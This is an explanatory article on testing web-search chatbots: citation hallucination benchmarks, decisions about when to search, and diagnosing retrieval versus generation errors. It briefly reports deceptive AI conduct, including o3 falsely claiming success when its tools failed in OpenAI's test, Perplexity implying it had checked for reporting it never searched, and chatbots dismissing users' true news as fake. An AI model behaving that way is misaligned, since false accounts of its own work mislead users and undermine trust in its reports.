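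Each conversation has three turns, and every question comes with an instruction to cite sources within the text. After the tested model answers the opening question, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-ups, each based on the conversation so far. Errors in early answers can therefore carry over into later ones. For the models that Fan and colleagues examined without search, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions reappeared later.

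Except in programming, the judge works claim by claim:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation. Fan and colleagues sampled up to five per answer, from 100 conversations in each field.
2. The judge searches for evidence, with up to five rounds of queries, and stops when it has enough.
3. It downloads full pages and PDFs, not just snippets, and selects the most relevant passages.
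4. It decides whether the cited source exists as described, and whether that source fully supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

For programming, the judge reads the whole answer and marks it as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, import or function. The overall average therefore combines three claim-level rates with one response-level rate, so it is neither the probability that a claim is hallucinated nor the probability that a response contains a hallucination.

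Two postgraduate students checked the judge on just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge matched their agreed verdicts 97.0% of the time on whether the source existed and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. SAFE matched them 94.0% and 81.8% of the time. The students agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time. So the judge is fairly good, though the sample is small and covers only one of the four fields.

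Fan and colleagues ran two models with and without search. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated claims, or of hallucinated answers in programming.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, off → on | GPT-5.2 Thinking, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 → 29.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 → 29.2 | 74.0 → 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 → 29.0 | 32.2 → 15.8 |
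| Average | 60.0 → 30.2 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's by more than a quarter. But the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on programming. Those increases could easily be chance, since each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 answers. Search made no clear difference in these two cases, which is still surprising because most of the information in both fields is online.

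Other settings can matter as much as search. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. This spread of almost eight points is larger than the effect of search on the same questions, so a tester who changed the reasoning effort and turned on search together could easily attribute the result to the wrong setting.

The pairing is also weaker than it appears in the table. The follow-up questions depend on the model's earlier answers, so after the first turn the model is answering different questions with search than without it. Writing all three questions in advance would make the comparison stricter but the conversations less natural.

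The results cover only two models, both from late 2025. Fan and colleagues left out Google's Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, and they didn't add search to openly available models whose own interfaces lacked it. The results show that search can leave many errors in place, but not how many remain in the products of late 2026.

### Real sources, unsupported claims

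For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often a citation failed because the source was wrong and how often the source didn't support the claim.

| Model | Source wrong or nonexistent, off → on | Claim not supported, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that search greatly reduces bad references but that supporting the content remains difficult. The proportional reductions support this conclusion. Bad references fell by about four-fifths for both models, while unsupported claims fell by 65% for Opus 4.5 and 30% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But unsupported claims were much more common to begin with, so they fell by at least as many percentage points as bad references did.

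The two kinds of failure also overlap, since a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the bad references from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source but misreport it. Among claims with a real source, the share that misreport it falls with search from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and from about 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. With search, a user who followed GPT-5.2's links in this test would nearly always have found a real document, but about half the time it wouldn't have fully supported the claim.

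Part of the reason may be that many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. They could find a paper's title and summary but not check its details. GPT cited more research papers than Claude, which cited encyclopedic sources more often. Fan and colleagues think this difference probably explains why GPT had more unsupported claims. If so, the gap between them partly reflects the kind of source each model chose, and a system could score better by citing easier sources.

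### Does asking for citations handicap a model without search?

A model without search has to produce titles, authors and years from its weights. It may state a medical guideline's recommendation correctly but get the guideline's exact name wrong. Under the judge's instructions for legal cases, a reference fails if one detail, such as the year, is wrong, and partial support for a claim counts as no support. The test therefore counts a true statement with a faulty citation as a hallucination.

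The citation requirement probably explains some of the gap between *HALLUHARD*'s results and OpenAI's. Without search, gpt-5-thinking was wrong on 1.1% to 3.7% of claims in OpenAI's tests, while Fan and colleagues reported hallucination rates of 87.3% on research questions and 83.8% on medical guidelines. *HALLUHARD* also uses more obscure questions and a different judge, so these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to citations. A tester could find out by adding a third run with no search and no request for citations, in which the judge checks only whether the claims are true.

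The programming results suggest that search does more than fix references. The judge in this field checks for invented software and ignores citations, yet search cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate from 32.2% to 15.8%. Search did nothing for Opus 4.5 in the same field, so this evidence comes from one model.

The handicap is unfair if the test is meant to measure how much medicine a model knows. But people do ask for references from models that can't look anything up. In a press report excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a researcher said that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong when reviewing scientific literature. Such a model could say that it can't verify the source, and *HALLUHARD* doesn't count that as a hallucination. An invented reference misleads the reader into thinking there is a document to check, so it bears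 on honesty as well as accuracy. However, the model's instructions encourage invented references by telling it to attach a citation to every sentence that relies on an outside source.

### When the answer was already in the weights

A score with search on doesn't show that the answers came from the search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests this with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that are supposed to need long, persistent browsing. With every tool removed, one openly available model, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5% of them correctly. Counting a question as solved if any of four attempts is right raises this figure, but it is still high for questions meant to require the web.

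MiniMax M2.5 rose from 44.5% closed-book to 73.0% with tools, a gain of 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 20.4% to 69.8%, a gain of 49.4 points. The two models score almost the same with search on, and only the closed-book run shows that DeepSeek got much more of its score from searching.

The researchers then tested six models with search that could return only irrelevant or misleading documents. They used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, in which labels identify the ones that support each answer, and removed those documents. All six models did worse than with no search at all. The average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

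*LiveBrowseComp* interprets the drop as a sign that models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and give up on correct guesses when they can't confirm them. The search records fit this interpretation. More than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search did return supporting evidence, the four models in this analysis used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

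The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of search, though, because the two conditions used different prompts. The closed-book prompt told the model to commit to an answer and, when uncertain, to make its "best educated guess". The default search prompt told it to cross-check sources, note uncertainty and avoid "unsupported speculation". A model that followed both prompts would guess without search and be more cautious with it. The scoring treats a missing answer as wrong, so some of the drop may come from models that found no evidence and declined to answer. That would be good for honesty, even though it lowers the score. Running both conditions with the same prompt, and counting declined answers separately, would show how much of the drop comes from caution.

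The OpenAI card describes a more direct test of what a model tells the user when search fails. OpenAI gave models tasks that needed a tool such as a web browser, then disabled the tool or made it return errors. Unlike in BrowseComp, an honest report of failure counted in the model's favour. OpenAI classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, against 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which it had trained to admit when it couldn't complete a task.

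To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. No model reached 2% on these without search. With search, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. (These scores are averages over four attempts, so they are lower than the best-of-four figures above.) The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 outscored DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp, 68.0% to 51.4%, but trailed it on the new questions, 33.9% to 37.6%.

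The new questions might be harder, or search engines might cover recent and obscure pages badly. In the researchers' test, people using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This makes a difference in difficulty less likely. The search tool could still be a problem, because all the models used the same service, and *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that a different index might have produced different scores.

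## Testing whether a system searches when it should

A model with a search tool doesn't use it on every question, so it can give a wrong answer that one search would have corrected. To find out how often this happens, a tester has to examine the decision to search separately from the search itself.

### What makes the decision

Sometimes a fixed rule determines whether a system searches, as in the OpenAI interface that always searches first. Microsoft's fastest mode sends the user's question straight to the search tool with no planning. Developers who use OpenAI's models can also control tool use with the `tool_choice` setting. Other rules only limit the number of searches. With Anthropic's tool, for example, a failed search counts towards the maximum, so a model limited to one search can't try again if it fails.

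More often, the model decides whether to search as it responds to the question. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) expects this decision to depend on two signals: low confidence in a remembered fact, and recognition that the question concerns something after the model's training data ends. Either signal can fail. For example, a model may not realise that a company has changed its chief executive.

A product can also use a router, which is software that selects tools based on the question and its context. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, explains that live search is slow and expensive, so platforms don't run it for every question. The companies do not disclose how their routers work.

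### How the search rate affects the error rate

Let p be the share of questions on which a system searches. Its overall error rate is

e = p · e(searched) + (1 − p) · e(not searched).

Suppose a system searches on 30% of questions and gets 5% of those wrong and 20% of the rest wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, it gives 15 wrong answers after searching and 140 without searching, for an error rate of 15.5%. Even a perfect search tool would remove only 15 of those 155 errors if the system kept searching on the same questions.

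Searching on every question could produce an error rate above or below 5%, because the 5% applies only to questions on which the system chose to search. These may be unusually easy to look up, such as today's exchange rate, while the other 700 may include calculations, or topics on which web pages disagree. Suppose that forcing a search on those 700 corrects 100 of the 140 wrong answers but makes 20 of the 560 right ones wrong. The system then makes 60 errors on those questions, plus the original 15, for an error rate of 7.5%. If the system had been searching only on its hardest questions, the rate could be below 5%.

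A tester therefore needs to run the same questions with search off, with the system deciding whether to search, and with search forced. The tester can't conclude from the 5% and 20% alone that search reduces errors, because the two figures come from different questions.

### Needed, unneeded and missed searches

A model needs to search when it can't answer a question correctly from memory. The run with search off shows which questions those are, though a tester should repeat it because a model can guess right once. Suppose that, with search off, the model in the example gives wrong answers to 180 of the 300 questions it searched for.

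| | Wrong from memory | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|
| System searched | 180 needed searches | 120 unneeded searches |
| System didn't search | 140 missed searches | 560 correctly skipped |

The system missed 140 of the 320 searches it needed, or 44%, and 40% of the searches it made were unneeded. A missed search leaves a wrong answer in place, although searching wouldn't always have corrected it. An unneeded search takes time and money, and occasionally replaces a right answer with a wrong one, but the search may still be useful to the reader, who gets a source to check.

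Kale gives a price of $10 per 1,000 searches for both OpenAI and Anthropic. At that price, forcing the 700 extra searches would cost $7 and prevent 80 errors, or about 9 cents per error, not counting the cost of processing the results. That is cheap for preventing an error about a drug dose, but a free chat service might not pay for extra searches on every casual question.

### *Look It Up*: two commercial models

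Kale tested two smaller commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in November 2025. One set of 783 questions covered facts from before May 2024, and each question specified a time (for example, who ran a certain company in 2021). Each model answered these with search off and again with up to two searches available, and stated its confidence each time. A second set of 288 questions was about the present, such as who runs the company now. For this set, Kale chose only questions whose answers had changed since the models' training and appeared in the top one or two Google results. The prompts didn't encourage searching.

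| Model | Past facts, search off | Past facts, search available | Current facts, search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% right | 84.6% right | 68.4% right |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% right | 74.7% right | 60.8% right |

Every question in the second set needed a search. GPT-5-mini searched on 87.5% of them and Haiku on 91.0%, and neither answered any correctly without searching. The formula can therefore separate errors due to missed searches from errors made after a search. For GPT-5-mini, 31.6% = 0.875 × e(searched) + 0.125 × 100%, so its error rate after a search was about 22%. Haiku's was about 33%. Missed searches account for roughly 40% of GPT-5-mini's errors and 23% of Haiku's. Haiku searched more often but was less accurate, so a high search rate doesn't ensure accuracy.

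These questions also contained obvious cues such as "currently". GPT-5-mini still failed to search on one in eight of them, and it might do worse on everyday questions whose wording doesn't show that the answer may have changed.

On the past facts, Haiku searched on 607 questions, including 244 that it had answered correctly without search. Searching made 26 of those answers wrong but corrected 246 others. For either model, search fees come to about three cents per additional right answer.

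Kale also measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. When search was available, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Haiku. Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident.

The figures don't quite support that conclusion. GPT-5-mini was right 84.6% of the time with search available, so even if it had claimed complete certainty on every answer, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy would have been only 0.154. A gap of 0.27 means that it was also underconfident on some answers, the calculation covered only some of the questions, or there is a mistake. GPT-5-mini's detailed counts also conflict with its overall accuracy. They list 505 right answers on 681 searched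 questions, but its overall accuracy requires about 662 right answers in total, so it would have had to get 157 right out of the other 102 questions. The large gains from search are probably real, since other tests also find them, but the calibration result needs replication.

The model's confidence before a search may be more useful. Kale simulated a rule that allows a search only when the model's confidence in its answer from memory falls below a threshold. This rule did better than searching on randomly chosen questions, and accuracy peaked well before every question led to a search. A real product would have to set the threshold in advance and run the model once before deciding whether to search, which takes some extra computation.

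Accuracy was also lower when models searched twice, which Kale attributes partly to badly written queries. However, models may search again mainly on harder questions, so this doesn't show that the second search reduced accuracy.

### *AdaSearch*: training the decision

Developers can also train a model to judge whether it knows enough to answer without searching. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) first examined Search-R1, an earlier method that gives a model access to search and rewards it for right answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way searched on every question, even though it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory.

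One way to discourage unnecessary searches is to reduce the reward slightly for each search. When Lin and colleagues tried this on a model with 3 billion weights, it got 33.2% of questions right, compared with 38.1% under Search-R1. The model had learned to skip necessary searches as well as unnecessary ones.

AdaSearch trains the decision separately from the answers:

1. The model practises the same questions under two prompts. One tells it to answer from memory and the other lets it search. It gets a reward only for a right answer.
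2. The model then answers each training question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers are right, the training software labels its knowledge of that question as sufficient.
3. The model practises predicting these labels. It writes out its reasoning before each decision and gets a reward for matching the label.

When a user asks a question, the model first decides whether to search, then receives either the memory prompt or the search prompt. Lin and colleagues argue that the written reasoning helps users understand that decision.

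AdaSearch made 34–38% fewer searches than Search-R1 but was slightly less accurate. The share of correct answers fell from 38.1% to 36.0% with a small Qwen model and from 40.7% to 39.0% with a small Llama model.

To score the decisions themselves, Lin and colleagues use an F1 score that treats correctly skipped searches as successes:

F1 = 2 × correct skips ÷ (2 × correct skips + missed searches + unneeded searches).

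AdaSearch scored 54.0% with Qwen and 60.6% with Llama. Search-R1 scored close to zero because it almost never skipped a search. This score suits a developer who wants to eliminate unneeded searches, but it can be high even when a system misses many needed ones. The system in the earlier table scores 81% despite missing 44% of the searches it needed. If needed searches counted as the successes instead, the same decisions would score 58%. A report should therefore give all four counts.

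The AdaSearch results have this weakness too. When the Qwen model decided to skip a search, it could answer from memory only 45% of the time on average, and the Llama model only 53%. About half of the skipped searches were therefore needed, so Lin and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the whole reduction as unnecessary searches. Their experiments also used models with at most 7 billion weights and, in the main tests, a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. The experiments show that training can help small models decide when to search, but they are weak evidence of how well today's commercial products decide.

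### The chatbots that denied the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. The technology magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. According to CJR, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" hours after the raid, and Perplexity, which promises users real-time content from the web, also denied it. *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, reports that ChatGPT denied the raid for much of the day and that users complained that chatbots dismissed their screenshots of the news as fake.

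Wired called the wrong answers expected behaviour, because a model's training data ends at a certain date. The Tow Center disagreed. It gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, two days after the wrong answers, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the Tow Center attributed the errors to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

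This explanation is plausible, and the training date can't be the whole problem for a product that can search. But one retest doesn't prove the explanation, because much more coverage was available by 5 January and CJR doesn't establish whether ChatGPT searched during Wired's test. If it did, the error could have come from the search results or from how the model used them. Levante-EMV suggests that free versions may skip searches to save time, but offers no evidence that this happened here.

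There is better evidence about Perplexity, whose spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that the system therefore devoted less computing to the question, which could have led it to answer from old data. If so, the mistake came from a router, and a test of the model's own judgement would have missed it.

Perplexity's answer also raises an honesty problem. It correctly said that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but it also claimed that no credible reporting supported the user's premise and that sensational claims probably came from misinformation. If the system hadn't searched for any reporting, this gave a false impression of what it had checked. It could have said that its information ended in late 2025 and that it hadn't looked for anything newer.

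A more careful test would repeat questions about a new event over several days, use both free and paid accounts, and record whether the chatbot searched for each answer. It would also include invented events, because a chatbot that confirms every rumour would have passed Wired's test.

CJR objects to Wired's advice to remember that chatbots may be out of date, because that advice leaves users to anticipate decisions they can't see or control. CJR considers it a product defect when a company advertises live search and its product fails to search on a simple question about current events. This standard is reasonable for the Maduro question, which no model could have answered correctly from its training data.

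## Finding which component caused a wrong answer

A system can search when it should and still give a wrong answer. The fault may lie in the query, the search index, the retriever, the retrieved passages or how the generator used them, and each needs a different fix. For example, retraining the generator won't help if it never received the right page.

To diagnose an error, a tester needs a reference answer and a record of the queries, the results and the text that the generator received. Outsiders rarely have this record.

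The tester should also confirm that the answer is wrong. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, tested a tool that diagnoses and repairs failed answers. They counted an answer as failed if it didn't exactly match the reference answer. Of 3,131 such failures, 376 (12%) were correct answers in a different form, such as "27 years old" instead of "27".

### Five checks

Suppose a user asks where Claude Shannon was born, and the system searches and answers Gaylord, Michigan. Shannon grew up in Gaylord, but he was born in Petoskey. Five checks can locate the fault:

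1. **Was the query sound?** For Jiao and colleagues, a valid query uses only names and facts from the user's question or from earlier search results. It must also look for relevant information and be specific enough to find it. "Claude Shannon birthplace" passes. "Gaylord hospital where Shannon was born" fails, because the model supplied Gaylord without any evidence.
2. **Did the index hold the answer?** The tester looks for a page that is known to give the birthplace. If the index doesn't contain one, no retriever could have found it.
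3. **Did the retriever return it?** If the query was sound and the index held the page, but the page isn't among the results, the retriever failed.
4. **Did the passages suffice?** The system may find Shannon's article but pass on only the opening lines, which might stop before the birthplace.
5. **Did the generator read them correctly?** If the passages give Petoskey as the birthplace and Gaylord as the childhood home, the generator confused the two.

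The first check is harder than it looks because a well-formed query can still be wrong. The tester has to trace each name in the query back to its source. Even then, a query that repeats a false name from the user's question will pass the check.

Doctor-RAG first checks whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. If they do, it classifies the failure as a reasoning error without judging the queries. This saves work and avoids blaming a bad query that happened to retrieve the right page. If the passages lack that information, the tool examines the queries to distinguish a "search error" (a bad query) from a "retriever error" (a good query for which the retriever didn't return adequate passages).

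Doctor-RAG doesn't check whether the index contains the needed page, so it also attributes errors caused by missing pages to the retriever. This matters less in the experiments, which used Wikipedia-style questions and a full copy of Wikipedia, than it would on the live web.

About 75% of the 3,131 failures came from insufficient evidence, with 1,633 labeled as retriever failures and 702 as bad queries. The experiments used small models and questions that require facts from several articles, so these proportions may not apply to commercial products.

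A system can also pass all five checks and give a wrong answer because the page is wrong, as in the earlier example of a page that gave Shannon's birth year as 1918.

### Measuring the passages and the reading separately

Researchers at Google use the term "sufficient context" for the fourth check. Passages are sufficient if a reader could get a plausible, definite answer to the question from them. The tester can judge this without knowing the right answer, so the idea is useful for new questions. But a page with false information can also be sufficient.

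Wrong answers fall into two groups, depending on whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question. If they were sufficient, the generator misread them or the source was wrong. If they were insufficient, an earlier component failed, but the generator also failed by answering when it could have said that it didn't know.

Long answers need a finer measure, because passages may support some parts and not others. RAGChecker, a 2024 tool by Ru, Qiu and colleagues, splits the answer and the reference answer into claims and scores the retriever and generator separately. Suppose the reference answer contains four claims. The retriever returns five passages, and the two useful ones together support three of those claims. The system's answer makes five claims, four of which the passages support. It includes two of the three reference claims supported by the passages.

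| Measure | Component | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | Retriever | Reference claims found in the passages ÷ all reference claims | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Context precision | Retriever | Useful passages ÷ all passages | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| Context utilisation | Generator | Reference claims found in both passages and answer ÷ those found in the passages | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| Faithfulness | Generator | Answer claims that the passages support ÷ all answer claims | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |

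The retriever missed one reference claim, and the generator left out another that the retriever had found. The generator also added one claim that was not in the retrieved text. RAGChecker counts such a claim as a hallucination if it is wrong and as the model's own knowledge if it is right.

### Errors in preparing and ranking documents

Systems that search a company's own documents can fail in more places. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types of error across four stages. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into chunks. The retriever then searches these chunks, and a separate model, the reranker, ranks the results and passes the best ones to the generator, which writes the answer.

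They ran 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine through such a system and used a language model to find and classify the errors. They then made two repairs. They split documents at sentence ends instead of at fixed lengths, and they retrieved more chunks and passed more of them to the generator.

| Stage | Example of an error | Errors before repairs | Errors after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
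| Chunking | One chunk names the Philippines, but the next, about typhoons, says only "the country", so a search misses it | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | A question concerns two companies, but every top result is about one of them | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | The retriever finds a defendant's sentence, but the reranker places it too low to reach the generator | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | The generator treats December 2021 as earlier than October 2021 | 272 | 288 |
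| Total | | 832 | 534 |

Generation errors rose slightly even though nobody changed the generator. The classification may be noisy, but there is also good reason to expect a rise, because Leung and colleagues assign each error to the earliest stage that went wrong. If the retriever misses a page that the generator would have misread anyway, they count it as a retrieval error. Once someone fixes the retriever, the same question can fail again as a generation error.

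The taxonomy leaves out faults in the documents themselves. That is reasonable for a system that searches a company's well-kept records, but not for one that searches the web.

### Six chatbots and the BBC

The largest recent study of such errors is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on news questions in February 2026, using their developers' own search tools. Each day for two weeks, software wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from each of six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The researchers accessed the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so they tested configured models rather than deployed systems, although the paper describes them as the systems that users meet.

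The models got 88.1% of 12,600 answers right, with individual accuracy ranging from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. These scores overstate the models' ability because each question came with five options. In a one-day comparison, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the models answered without options.

Three language models then classified the 1,497 errors, with a majority vote deciding most labels.

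| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The system found no relevant content, or too little | 38.8% |
| It found a relevant source with different details | 32.7% |
| It misread the evidence or overrode it | 19.3% |
| It gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |

The third row combines five of the study's categories. The largest, at 8.2% of all errors, is the model overriding the evidence with prior beliefs or its own reasoning. Misreading the correct source accounts for only 3.3%.

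Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck because the first two rows add up to more than 70%. This convincingly describes where answers went wrong, but it is weaker evidence that the retriever was at fault, because the study has no category for bad queries. If a model wrote a poor query and found nothing, the error would probably count as a retrieval failure. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that writing queries and selecting sources are partly the model's work, so the model itself may have caused some of the 70%.

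The search index may also cause some of the errors. The BBC restricts AI companies' use of its pages, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never cited it, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers. A search tool that follows the BBC's restrictions may be unable to return the original article, however good the query. But other outlets often carried the same facts, and Claude still got 90.4% right.

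In other cases, the system may not have made a mistake at all. BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language sources put the figure at 10–12%. A model that gave the higher figure had read its source correctly, but the test marked it wrong because the question was based on the BBC article. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong".

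Such errors help explain why every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% or more in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. However, all the requests came from servers in the United States, which may have led the search tools to favour English pages.

The study also shows that counting wrong answers understates retrieval failures, because a model can often pick the right option even when its search finds nothing. On the US and Canada questions, the models still got 51–61% right with search turned off, through background knowledge or guessing.

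In a separate test, Suzgun and colleagues inserted a false detail into each question. One question, for example, attributed another organisation's figure to the Heritage Foundation. Across four models, accuracy fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). The user makes the first error in such cases, but a careful system would detect it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false details but chose the right option only 46% of the time, so detecting a false premise and recovering from it are partly separate skills.

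### When memory and documents disagree

The generator can draw on both its weights and the retrieved passages. These sometimes conflict, and neither should always take precedence. A recent document is more reliable than the weights on who runs a company today, but a model that can correctly give Shannon's birth year from its weights shouldn't change its answer because one web page has it wrong.

To find out whether a model answers from memory or from a supplied document, a tester can first ask the question with no documents, then ask it again with a document that gives a different answer. Changing a single fact in a real document works well, because the model can't have learned the altered version in training. The tester also needs cases where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. Otherwise, a model that ignores every document would seem good at rejecting false ones.

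Leung and colleagues use the term "parametric overreliance" for errors where a model relies on memory instead of the retrieved documents. Their automated classifier found this in only 4 of the 832 errors. But the questions were mostly about companies and court cases that the model was unlikely to know from training, so it had few memories that could conflict with the documents. The category also overlaps with others. In their example, the documents don't give a company's total liabilities, and the model invents a calculation that produces $85 million, which could equally be classified as a failure to decline to answer.

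Overriding the evidence was more common in the BBC test, especially for Gemini 3 Pro. Overrides accounted for 21.2% of that model's errors, compared with 5.8–9.7% for the others. Some were attempts to be helpful, such as rounding the article's 35.76 km to 40 km. Gemini 3 Pro still had the third-highest accuracy, so its tendency to depart from a source may also have helped it on other questions.

### Failures with the right passages

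A generator can also make the opposite mistake of following its passages too readily. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied this inside Llama 3 8B, a small openly available model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each refining the results of the one before. For each answer, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each piece of text at each layer contributed to later layers and to the answer.

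One study compared graphs of how information passed through the model for 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three sets of questions. The graphs for right answers tended to have longer chains, more connections and more activity in the middle layers, while those for wrong answers had shorter chains and were dominated by a few points. This comparison doesn't isolate reading errors, because the retrieved text didn't always contain the answer. A wrong answer's graph might have few connections because the model had no useful evidence to process.

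To address this problem, Guo and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they gave the model 667 questions, each with a mixture of supporting and irrelevant passages. When the model answered wrongly, the links in the graph were weaker among the words of the question and stronger from the question to answer words that matched the passages. They infer that the model relied on text that resembled the question before it had properly worked out what the question meant.

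They then tested this explanation by changing the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how strongly each word draws on others. In the early layers, they increased attention within the question by 50% and reduced attention to the passages by 50%. In later layers, they increased the question's influence on the answer. These changes required no retraining and raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

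This is better evidence of a cause than the graphs alone, because the researchers changed the suspected process and the answers improved. But more than a third of the answers were still wrong, and other changes of similar size might have helped as much. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

The remedy reduces the documents' influence, so it might also make the answers worse if the model already ignores its documents. A developer therefore needs a more specific diagnosis than "generator error" to know what to change.

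### How reliable is automated diagnosis?

Reading thousands of failed searches by hand takes too long, so developers often give the job to another language model. Leung and colleagues checked their classifier against their own labels for 377 errors. It chose the same stage as they did 57.8% of the time, compared with about 28% expected by chance. For the 16 specific error types, its accuracy was 40.3%.

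The classifier also attributed too many of these errors to the generator. It chose the generator for 122, but the researchers agreed on only 62 and attributed 40 of the others to retrieval. A developer who trusted the classifier would put too much work into the generator. Running it repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because it can be consistent without being accurate. It gave the same error type in all ten runs for 388 of the 832 errors.

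Jiao and colleagues report a much better figure of 81.3%, but they tested their tool against labels from a larger language model, which also produced the tool's training labels. The figure therefore measures how well the smaller model matches the larger one, not how often either is correct. Even against those labels, the tool recognised only 62.0% of bad queries, compared with 89.1% of retriever errors. Jiao and colleagues call the distinction between the two "inherently ambiguous".

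The BBC labels are uncertain too. All three judges agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of errors. For another 9.4%, each judge chose a different cause, and a fixed order of priority decided the label. Retrieval's share is so large that a moderate number of wrong labels wouldn't change the main result, but the shares of the smaller categories are less certain.

Automated diagnosis is therefore good enough to suggest which repair to try first, but whether the repair works is a better test of what caused the error. A wrong label may make little difference to whether the repair succeeds. Jiao and colleagues repeated the repairs on 587 answers that their tool had misdiagnosed, this time using the larger model's labels. The share of successful repairs rose only from 17.2% to 19.8%, partly because the repairs for bad queries and failed retrieval are similar.

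### Blame by substitution

A tester can replace one component and run the same questions again instead of classifying each error. Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, reports such a test in *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026). Replacing GPT-5.6 Terra's built-in search with You.com's raised its accuracy by 3.66 points. The test compares two search tools, so it doesn't show how many errors a perfect one would remove.

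The tester can estimate how many errors come from poor retrieval by replacing the retrieved text with passages a person chose because they contain the answer. Replacing the generator with a careful reader, such as an expert who sees only the system's passages, shows how many errors come from poor reading.

| Passages | Reader | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The system's | The system's generator | 40% |
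| Perfect | The system's generator | 22% |
| The system's | Careful reader | 30% |
| Perfect | Careful reader | 5% |

Perfect passages save 18 points if introduced first (40 − 22), but 25 if the careful reader is already in place (30 − 5). The careful reader saves 10 points if introduced first and 17 if second. Each improvement helps more after the other because the system needs both passages that contain the answer and a reader that can find it there.

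Adding together the improvements from replacing each component separately can easily overstate the total. If the retrieval team reports an improvement of 25 points and the generator team reports 17, they claim 42 points between them, although replacing both components gives an improvement of only 35.

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, solves this by averaging each component's saving over every possible order:

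Retriever: (18 + 25) ÷ 2 = 21.5 points

Generator: (10 + 17) ÷ 2 = 13.5 points

The shares now add up to 35. The remaining 5% of wrong answers may come from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or mistakes by the careful reader.

The Shapley value is a sensible way to divide the total, but it doesn't identify a single true cause. The improvements from replacing each component separately add up to 28 points, so 7 of the 35 appear only when the tester replaces both. If neither replacement ever makes a right answer wrong, then at least 7 in every 100 questions need both repairs. For those questions, it makes no sense to ask which component caused the error. The Shapley value splits the 7 points equally between the two components.

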